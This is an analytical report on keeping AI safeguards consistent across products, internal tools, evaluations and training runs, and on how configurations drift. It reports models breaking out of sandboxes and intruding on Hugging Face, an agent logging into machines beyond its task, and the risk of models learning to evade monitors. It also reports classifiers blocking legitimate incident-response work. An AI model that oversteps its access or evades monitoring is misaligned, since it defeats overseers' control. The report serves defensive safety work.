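# Keeping AI safeguards consistent across public products and internal research deployments

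## Where AI safeguards sit and how models reach their users

AI safeguards are measures that limit what an AI model does or what its actions can affect. They include training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, monitors that review its actions, and isolated computing environments that keep those actions from affecting other systems. A company that develops a large model normally runs it in several settings at once: a consumer app, an interface for software developers, other companies' cloud platforms, its own staff's coding tools, and tests and further training. Each of these settings is called a surface. Safeguards can differ considerably between surfaces, even when the model is the same.

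Anthropic deliberately offers one of its Claude models under two names, with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing and risks, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. The two products therefore differ only in what surrounds the model. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block hazardous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed and is available to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

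### One request through a consumer app

Suppose someone using Fable in claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, asks for code that breaks into a company's mail server.

The app first puts a system prompt before the request. The prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company, in ordinary text, and it has a measurable effect. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

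The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that screens text and can block it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two ways to build one. A developer can use an ordinary language model to check whether a text is harmful, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive at scale, or train a dedicated model, which takes longer to develop but costs less to run. A probe costs even less to run. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text. Fable's cyber protection uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass whatever looks cyber-related to a trained classifier. The results from both determine whether the traffic is blocked.

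The classifiers would probably block the mail-server request. Anthropic says that on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the classifiers flag a request to Fable, so what happens after a block depends partly on which interface the user is on.

A model may still refuse a request that gets past the classifiers, because of its safety training. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals and good answers, then train it further using human or AI judgments of its responses.

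If the model doesn't decline a request, the next point of control is the harness, which is the software around the model. A language model only produces text. The harness supplies the model with instructions and tools, carries out the actions specified in that text, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Much of the practical control sits in the harness because it determines which tools exist, which files they can open and whether a person has to approve a step first.

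An output classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it and cut it off. The company can also review its logs afterwards. The logs matter because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time is easy to get around. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for such users across accounts, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

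### The same model on other surfaces

A developer API lets a customer's program call the model directly. The app's system prompt no longer applies, and the customer can write one or use none. The customer usually supplies the harness too. The model keeps its safety training, and the developer can still run its classifiers because the traffic passes through its servers. Whether the developer runs them depends on who is calling. For example, Anthropic ran its own cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 through the API with safeguards off.

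When customers access a model through a cloud platform, a second company is involved besides the developer. OpenAI's developer documentation, which includes *Evaluation best practices*, has separate guides for two such platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Someone has to decide which company runs the classifiers, which keeps the logs and which reads them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorized Microsoft employees assess content that automated classifiers have flagged.

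A coding agent that an AI company builds for its own staff is an internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available exclusively within the organization that develops it. They argue that such systems often run with fewer safeguards and far more access than public ones. An internal system may read the company's private code or launch training runs, and some employees can rewrite its system prompt. The company accepts this partly because the users are its employees rather than anonymous strangers.

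OpenAI's account of its own practice fits only half of that description. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internally deployed models do have wide access. They can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, as 日本時事新聞 reported. But OpenAI also puts classifiers against cyber and biological misuse on its internal models, in the same configuration as on its public ones. By default, it requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to run Auto-Review, a feature that judges risky-looking operations and sends them back to the user. This account is OpenAI's own, published after a summer of incidents had forced changes. Kwon and Casper were writing earlier and about the industry in general, so both accounts may well be accurate.

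Developers can also monitor internal use more closely than public use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in OpenAI's standard internal coding setups, the monitor receives the full conversation history, including tool calls and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

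An evaluation tests, under set conditions, what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards can interfere with this measurement. Fable's classifiers fired on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the older Opus 4.8 did the work, and Fable performed almost identically to Opus. Because these results reflected the product's performance rather than the underlying model's capabilities, Anthropic reported results for Mythos with safeguards off. On ExploitBench, a benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos produced complete working exploits in 222 of 410 runs.

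When the classifiers are off, a capability test depends heavily on its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the model's actions. In 2026, models being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems outside their sandboxes.

The last surface is the training run. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks while software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights toward whatever scored well. The model may use tools throughout. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. 日本時事新聞 gives two further reasons why OpenAI controls research more tightly than internal use. Research setups can be much larger than anything customers run (in one case, 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of operations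 that no person reviews individually.

OpenAI trains its frontier models offline. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the physical computer, and network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Monitoring covers all frontier-model activity during training, and if it detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job.

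This is the usual pattern, as far as company documents show. Individual companies depart from it, and the entries for resellers are the least certain.

| Surface | Safety training | System prompt | Classifiers | Monitoring | Limits on tools and network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer app | Complete | Developer's | On | Logs, with later investigation | Developer's harness |
| Developer API | Complete | Customer's | Usually on; fewer for some vetted customers | Logs, with later investigation | Mostly the customer's harness |
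| Cloud reseller | Complete | Customer's | Varies by platform | Reseller may do its own review | Customer's harness and the platform |
| Staff coding agent | Usually complete | Developer's, sometimes open to staff changes | Varies; same as public at OpenAI | Often covers whole sessions | Broad access to internal systems |
| Capability evaluation | Complete, partial or absent | Written for the test | Often off | Varies; all frontier models at OpenAI | Sandbox |
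| Reinforcement learning run | Often unfinished | Written for the task | Not a main protection | Varies; all frontier models at OpenAI | Strict isolation; offline at OpenAI |

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Only the training column describes something inside the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from a research organization that studies AI governance, draws the line in much the same place. At the model level it puts the filtering of training data and the training that follows. Monitoring and access control belong to the deployment level. (It adds a governance level for the evaluations that inform decisions about release.)

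Model-level safeguards such as refusal training are part of the weights, so they don't have to be added again when the model is deployed on a new surface. Anthropic relied on this when it launched an earlier pair of models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior such as deception and inferred that Fable 5 would show a similar level because the underlying model was the same.

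Every other safeguard is separate software or a setting that engineers have to attach again on each surface. A system prompt protects only the conversations that contain it, and a classifier screens only the traffic routed through it. The model runs without either, so if engineers forget to connect one, there is no error message and no complaint from users, who may even find the tool a little faster. Protections can therefore differ between surfaces, and actual settings can gradually depart from intended ones, a problem known as configuration drift.

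Safety training is carried in a model's weights, but a customer or researcher can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. According to the Frontier Model Forum, dozens of harmful examples are sometimes enough.

Probes are separate from a model's weights but depend on those specific weights, because they read the model's activations. They generally need retraining for each new version, so a new research model could be deployed with all the monitoring software in place but a probe that no longer works properly. Retraining is often quick, but someone has to remember to do it.

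Training changes what a model is inclined to do, but a network limit applies regardless of the model's inclinations, as long as the limit has no flaws. This is the main argument for putting sandboxes and permissions around models whose training is unfinished or has failed in a way nobody has noticed.

### Privilege and least privilege

The privileges of a person, program or model are the systems and data it may use and the actions it may take. Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that each should have only the privileges its current task requires. The principle hardly matters for a chatbot that answers questions, but it is central for an agent that works in a company's systems for hours, because the easiest way to set up such an agent is to let it act with the credentials of the employee who started it.

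An engineer might ask an agent to fix one program on one machine. The engineer's credentials also give access to a dozen other machines, the team's code and perhaps some customer data. If the agent holds those credentials, it can reach all of that, although the job needs almost none of it.

OpenAI built a new monitor for a model designed to work alone for long periods, and tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists some of the actions the monitor missed. In one case, the agent noticed that a computing resource was missing. While looking for it, the agent logged in without good reason to other live machines under its owner's namespace, the area of the computing cluster assigned to that employee. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, but failed.

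OpenAI judged the episode to be of low severity, which seems fair. But neither the model's judgment nor the monitor stopped the agent, and the episode apparently stayed small because the agent could not get from one employee's machines to another's. Under least privilege, the agent would have had access only to the machines its task needed, so it would also have been blocked at the first of that employee's other machines.

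The Frontier Model Forum describes several measures for restricting models, including restricted file permissions, human approval before code runs, time limits on autonomous work, and database access based on what the user is authorized to see. The last measure keeps an agent from exceeding its user's access but doesn't limit it to the access its job requires. One way to do that is to give the agent its own account, so administrators can set its permissions separately. OpenAI lists agent identity among the protections for the persistent agents it runs, alongside sandboxing and Auto-Review.

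### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is a variant that has not been trained to refuse requests. Kwon and Casper describe such models as designed to comply with any request. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, has the same weights as the public product and refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards around Mythos, while a helpful-only variant also lacks the safeguard inside the weights.

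Laboratories keep these variants chiefly because refusals hide capabilities. If a model declines to help with a dangerous task, the tester learns little about what an attacker could get after bypassing the refusal. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and measured only persuasion of simulated people. Outside evaluators may also get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Comparing the two can give some idea of how much difference the training makes.

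The other reason is convenience. Kwon and Casper note that companies use helpful-only models in research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful to them. For example, a researcher who needs thousands of harmful requests to train a classifier would get little help from a model that won't write them.

When a model's own safeguards are removed, all remaining protection has to come from outside the model, wherever it runs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers who give anyone a version with reduced safeguards might verify who the users are, require good security practices, and watch for warning signs such as access from unexpected places. It allows for an exception where users handle sensitive or classified information, since detailed monitoring may then be inappropriate and developers have to rely more on access controls.

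## What it means for safeguards to be consistent

A company that calls its safeguards consistent could mean any of three standards, and safeguards that meet one can fail another.

Identity, the strictest of the three standards, requires every surface to run the same safeguards with the same settings. An auditor can check this by comparing two lists. Equivalence lets the safeguards differ if they protect about equally well against the same harm. For example, a company might leave out a classifier on one surface because a sandbox there stops whatever the classifier would have stopped. Somebody then has to show that the sandbox does this, which takes much more work than comparing lists. Proportionality lets the amount of protection vary too. Protection should grow with the model's capability, privilege, and exposure, which depends on how many people can use the model and how much the company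 knows about them. Proportionality is the most sensible of the three in principle, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a company that wants to drop a safeguard can nearly always find a reason why the risk is small.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic deliberately gives Fable and Mythos different safeguards, so the pair does not meet the identity standard. The newest models, version 5.2, keep the same arrangement as 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

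Anthropic splits the product because much security work is dual use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. The defender and the attacker may send the model exactly the same request, so a classifier that reads only the request has to block both or pass both. With two products, Anthropic can also consider who is asking.

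A single strict setting is hardest on people with legitimate work in the blocked fields. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers cautiously and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes many people who never mention malware. A malware analyst would presumably have triggered them for much of the working day.

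Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it eliminated were false alarms, but a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests. Attempts to get past the safeguards provide better evidence. For the original Fable 5, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress toward one in a brief trial.

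Mythos customers face a different kind of check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes three tiers of access to models with looser cyber classifiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can have it | Main security conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals, with no default limit on users | Identity check, multi-factor authentication, API keys replaced at least weekly |
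| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Adds phishing-resistant login, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organizations, up to 25 users | Adds single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices and a review involving the US government |

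An organization that exceeds its number of seats loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain off limits in all tiers, and the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

This is a fairly clear example of proportionality. The capability stays the same while the exposure shrinks from the whole public to a couple of dozen identified people. It is harder to say whether the protection is also equivalent. Weekly key changes and background checks make it difficult for an outsider to get in, but they do much less to stop an approved tester from attacking someone. For that risk, Anthropic relies on retaining and reviewing the customer's data.

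The program's rules are awkward on Amazon Bedrock. By default, the program requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't support yet. Anthropic therefore offers the program there only to organizations that already have an exemption from data retention, presumably because it has already excused them from the review. As a result, the only Bedrock customers who can have the looser classifiers are those whose data Anthropic doesn't keep.

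Claude Enterprise customers outside the program can still use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. The product's narrow scope partly replaces the vetting used elsewhere.

### Customer-held logs as an equivalent safeguard

With the first Fable, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Banks, law firms and other regulated customers often couldn't accept this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers them an alternative in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee having to read them. The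 Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

For stolen credentials, the substitute looks about as good as the original, and perhaps better, because the customer knows its own users and has a strong reason to act. It looks weaker when the threat comes from the customer's own people, because the organization then has to investigate itself. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that customers will now have to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't say how long the rolling window is, so it's hard to tell how much an attacker could hide by spacing activity out.

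A plainer weakness is that the safeguards are not equivalent until the new system is available, however good the finished design is. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the system was ready, and as late as November 2026 its help page still described the system as not generally available. Customers with this exemption can also join the Cyber Verification Program, so some may have both looser classifiers and no retained logs in the meantime.

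### Tests that must run without classifiers

A capability test can't use the same safeguards as a public product, because working classifiers would distort the result. OpenAI (2026) says it ran a cybersecurity benchmark in July without the production classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity so that it could estimate the models' maximal capabilities. It also deliberately left off its newer safeguards for long-running models. During the test, the models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

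OpenAI switched off more safeguards than the test required. A safeguard that stops the model from writing an exploit ruins a test of exploit writing, but a monitor that stops the run only when the model goes outside the exercise doesn't affect the score for work inside it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected what happened. A proportional standard would have called for extra protection around the test.

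Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why cyber tests need consistent safeguards. These tests reward a model for being persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so an escape that is rare in any single run becomes likely overall.

Monitoring is more complicated during training, because a model might learn to evade a monitor that stops it from earning a reward. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in its training environments to avoid encouraging this. Copying a safeguard unchanged from a test to a training run could therefore make the model harder to monitor, which is a reason not to require identical safeguards, even where nobody wants less protection.

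### Hugging Face's blocked defense

While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first used frontier models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

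The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch drew more attention than the attack. Hugging Face did not say whose models had blocked the work, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

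Consistency in the sense of uniformity was part of the problem, because the safeguards treated an incident responder exactly as they would have treated an attacker. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, so the actual attacker did not face the same restrictions. The blocks also pushed the incident response onto a system where no model provider could monitor it. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

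Verified access is the proportional answer, but defenders need it before an attack. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, introduced in October, covers incident response, and Anthropic aims to review applications within two days. The intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, so a company that applied after discovering a similar breach could easily be too late. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked from some permitted work. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its own trusted access program.

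### Exemptions, gaps, misconfigurations and drift

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the differences described so far. Other differences are accidental, and outsiders may be unable to tell which are which.

An exemption is a recorded decision to run a model without a safeguard for a stated purpose. A coverage gap occurs when nobody has extended a safeguard to a surface, but nobody has decided to leave it out either. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, which may have been wrong from the first day. Drift is a gradual move away from the right settings, often through changes that each seem harmless.

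Deliberate exemptions from safeguards and accidental gaps in them can look alike, as two cases involving Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 show. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, Claude models reached real computer systems from another organization's test environment. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In both cases, the models were running without cyber safeguards under an exemption, and the network traffic alone would have looked much the same. But the institute had deliberately given its model internet access, while in the July 30 incidents a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

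Anthropic's account of its own systems illustrates the remaining kinds, including a coverage gap. From April the company had put great effort into security, at one point moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It says this work did not cover evaluations, especially third-party ones. Most evaluations got only an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

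Another incident that spring was closer to drift. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and, while investigating, found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. The categories therefore overlap, because slow drift can produce misconfigurations.

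Telling them apart still matters because they need different repairs. An engineer can correct a wrong setting, but a gap has no setting, so somebody has to notice that the surface exists. An exemption may need no repair if its reason still holds. The company's records can distinguish them by showing what it intended, who decided to depart from that, and when. The date matters because a company can make a gap look like an exemption by writing down a reason after an incident. Even a genuine record doesn't protect anything unless some system enforces its terms on every run.

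### Replacing what an exemption removes

Good measurement, defensive research and fewer false refusals are all sound reasons to switch a safeguard off, but something else should replace it. Security engineers call the replacement a compensating control. A single control can fail, as happened in the July tests. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment, and when that was wrong, nothing else stopped the models.

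Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The default is a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the tester verifies the configuration before each evaluation.
- Before the real runs begin, the model itself tries to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the exercise is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
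- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model leaves that scope.

Anthropic specifies that the prompt should instruct the model that it "should not access the internet", rather than tell it that it has no access. The prompts in the July 30 cases falsely stated that the models had no access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt whether the systems they found were real.

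These measures leave the score intact, and they don't all depend on the same setting being right. In its technical report, OpenAI also calls for prevention, detection and mitigation controls that don't rely on one another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. The company had concluded that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

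Compensation can slow a company's work. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls, and Anthropic paused its external cyber tests of unreleased models until the new practices were ready. There is also no agreed way to compare, say, a classifier with a sandbox, so a claim that one makes up for the other always rests partly on judgment. These problems are a good argument for running the same safeguards everywhere by default and justifying only the exceptions, even though requiring identical safeguards fails in every hard case above.

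### Average coverage figures

A company that makes few exceptions to its safeguards may still be exposed to most of its original risk, depending on where those exceptions fall. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

If a monitor covers 95% of a company's agent runs, and each uncovered run is 100 times as likely to cause an incident as a covered one, then the uncovered runs produce about 84% of the expected incidents. Out of every 100 runs, the 95 covered ones contribute 95 units of risk and the 5 uncovered ones contribute 500, which is 500/595 of the total.

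If *u* is the share of runs that safeguards don't cover, and an uncovered run is *r* times as likely to cause an incident as a covered one, then uncovered runs account for *ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*) of incidents.

| Runs covered | Uncovered runs 10 times as risky | 100 times as risky | 1,000 times as risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 34% of incidents | 84% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

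The arithmetic affects where effort should go. In the original example, halving the risk of every covered run would prevent only 8% of incidents. Moving 1% of all runs from the uncovered to the covered level of risk would prevent about 17%, although the company's headline figure would rise only from 95% to 96%.

That second estimate assumes the monitor would make those runs as safe as the others, which it might not. Uncovered runs can be riskier both because nobody is watching them and because of the work they involve, such as a cyber test with the model's refusals reduced. Extending the monitor addresses the first cause but may do little about the second. The example also treats all incidents as equally serious.

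SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic escaped monitoring. That is reassuring if the unmonitored runs are 100 times as risky as the rest, since they would then cause up to about 9% of incidents, but at 1,000 times the risk they would cause up to about half. Unusual work also tends to happen in the custom and local setups that the monitor missed, and a figure for coding traffic leaves out capability tests and training runs. A company would give a much better idea of its safety by reporting coverage separately for each surface, along with what the models in the uncovered part can reach.

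## How protections drift apart

Coverage figures measure a company's safeguards at one moment. A company could have the right safeguards on every surface in January and find by June that several surfaces are less protected, although nobody decided to weaken anything. This configuration drift usually comes from ordinary work, such as copying settings, making hurried repairs and leaving old systems running.

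### The baseline

An organization can measure drift only if it has a record of the intended settings. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) calls this record a baseline configuration, meaning a set of specifications that the organization has formally reviewed and agreed on, and can change only through a defined procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this widely used guide for federal agencies, but companies can follow it voluntarily.

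Under the procedure, an engineer requests a change, and colleagues analyze its effect on security and test it. At least one authorized person other than the requester must approve it. Once the change is live, staff verify it and update the baseline. From then on, they compare the live system with the baseline and try to match any difference to an approved request.

Johnson and colleagues allow an organization to have separate baselines for development, testing and production, so the method doesn't require identical safeguards everywhere. Fable and Mythos, for example, could each match their own baseline perfectly and still have different safeguards.

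The baseline can also be wrong. In the NIST guide, a new baseline implies that the organization has approved every change since the previous one. A team that records whatever is running today as its new baseline would therefore approve all the drift so far without reviewing it. A system missing from the inventory has no baseline at all. The guide gives the example of a technician who tests a new firewall and forgets to remove it from the network, where it may let intruders in.

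Some researchers use the word "drift" more broadly. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) include misconfigurations that exist from the first day, such as permissions that apply to only some of the services they should. This difference in definition matters when comparing studies.

### Copied settings

In the simplest case, safeguards diverge because a team copies a good setting to several surfaces and then maintains each copy separately.

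Suppose a company updates a classifier's settings ten times in a year, and engineers copy each update by hand to four surfaces: the consumer app, the API, the staff coding tool and the evaluation harness. If the engineers are careful and each of the 40 copies has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power 40, or about 67%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistake.

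| Reliability of each copy | 10 updates (40 copies) | 25 updates (100 copies) | 50 updates (200 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 67% chance that all are right | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |

Real mistakes probably aren't independent. If the instructions for an update are unclear, all four engineers may misread them in the same way. In the extreme case, where the four copies of an update are always right or wrong together, the chance of a clean year rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. But any mistake then affects every surface, so someone has to compare the surfaces with the baseline, not just with one another, to find it.

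The usual remedy is to stop copying. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes how the company's engineers write settings as programs, from which software generates the final configuration files. When an engineer changes a shared module, the software regenerates every configuration that depends on it, according to *Facebook Configurator*, a summary of the company's methods from Continuous Delivery 2.0.

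Generating the files doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of wrong settings. Forty copies with a 1% error rate produce 0.4 wrong settings on average, and so do 10 shared updates with the same error rate that each reach four surfaces. But reviewers have 10 changes to check instead of 40, so they can check each one much more thoroughly.

### Emergency changes

Engineers often have good reasons to bypass the approved procedure. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, studied companies' cloud infrastructure, where engineers describe the servers and networks they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform makes the real systems match. Their interviews at a major cloud provider turned up three common situations in which engineers skip the files:

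- During an outage, they need a fix at once and use whichever tool is fastest.
- When tuning performance, they try many values, and clicking a button is easier than editing code for every trial.
- While debugging a live system, they switch on extra logging or set up a temporary dashboard.

Drift begins when nobody adds these emergency changes to the files afterwards. The NIST guide permits them but expects the people who approve changes to review them as soon as practical. That review depends on somebody reporting the change after the outage, when there is other work to do.

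A safeguard can also disappear if an engineer adds it by hand and nobody records it in the configuration files. Terraform normally prevents drift by making systems match those files, so its next update may overwrite a manual change. Suppose an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox on a Saturday, and the engineer on call closes the network route manually. If nobody edits the file, a routine update on Monday could open the route again.

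Terraform also can't detect resources that people created without it. If a researcher sets up a cluster by hand for a weekend experiment, comparing Terraform's files with the systems it manages won't reveal that cluster.

Yang and colleagues built a system that finds such changes in the cloud provider's activity logs and writes the missing updates to the files. They tested it on 372 changes they had introduced into five real Terraform projects. Given three attempts, it produced a correct repair in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. These results are encouraging about repair, but the study doesn't measure how common drift is, because the researchers introduced it themselves.

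### Exceptions without an end date

A secure setting sometimes breaks a program that people need. If a team can't resolve the conflict, the NIST guide calls for the team to document the deviation and get it approved. The deviation then becomes part of the baseline, so comparing the system with its baseline won't flag the deviation, even if the program that needed it was removed years ago.

An AI company's protections could easily drift apart through an exemption for testing. For example, the company might give an evaluator an access key that turns off the cyber classifiers for a two-week test. If the key still works in the third week, the exemption has outlasted its purpose, but a tool that checks only for changed settings would miss this because none have changed. The exemption needs an expiry date, and the system that accepts the key has to enforce it.

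### Changes that conflict with each other

Two teams can each make a sensible change and together weaken a safeguard. Suppose a company keeps logs of agent activity for 30 days and reviews them weekly. One team cuts storage to seven days, which is just long enough for the weekly review. Another team, short of reviewers, starts reviewing every two weeks, which would be fine with 30 days of logs. With both changes, half the logs are deleted before anyone reads them.

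Conflicts between settings account for a substantial share of real failures. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Depending on the system, 70% to 85.5% of the cases came from mistakes in setting parameters. Of those mistakes, 12.2% to 29.7% were inconsistencies between values, and 38.1% to 53.7% broke a clear format or rule, so an automatic checker could have caught them.

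In 21.7% to 57.3% of cases, the error involved settings outside the system under study, sometimes on a different machine. This seems especially relevant to AI safeguards, since one team may own the sandbox, another the network and a third the monitor. Each team can check its own settings, find them correct and miss an error in another team's settings.

The percentages probably don't transfer to AI safeguards. Yin and colleagues studied ordinary software, using problems that users had noticed and reported. Users may never report a safeguard that has stopped working, so a similar collection of AI cases would miss many of the most important failures.

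### Microsoft's forgotten test account

A well-known example of a neglected system comes from Microsoft. In November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the company's network. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes how the attackers got in by trying common passwords on a small number of accounts. They spaced out the attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid attention. One of the accounts belonged to an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that no product used. That account didn't have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

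In the test tenant, the attackers found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, and they used it to give themselves access to corporate mailboxes. A test tenant should not make such an attack easy. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reported that the attackers read a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, around two months after it began.

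The attack needed both weaknesses. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the password attack, and without the application's privileges the attackers would have been confined to a test area with little worth stealing.

Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policies would ensure that it had multi-factor authentication. The company had improved its standard for new systems but had not brought this old one up to it. The tenant's settings may not have changed at all in the years before the attack. A system can fall below the current standard without changing, so looking only for recent changes isn't enough.

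Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application had such wide access. Someone may have approved the access for a project and never withdrawn it, or it may have been a mistake from the start. The Stack noted that Microsoft's initial statement, published on January 19, gave few details of how the attackers got from the test account into corporate systems. It also quoted Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for a Microsoft competitor, who argued that flaws in Microsoft's cloud identity services had exposed other companies too. If he is right, neglect was only part of the cause, though it still explains why this account was such an easy target.

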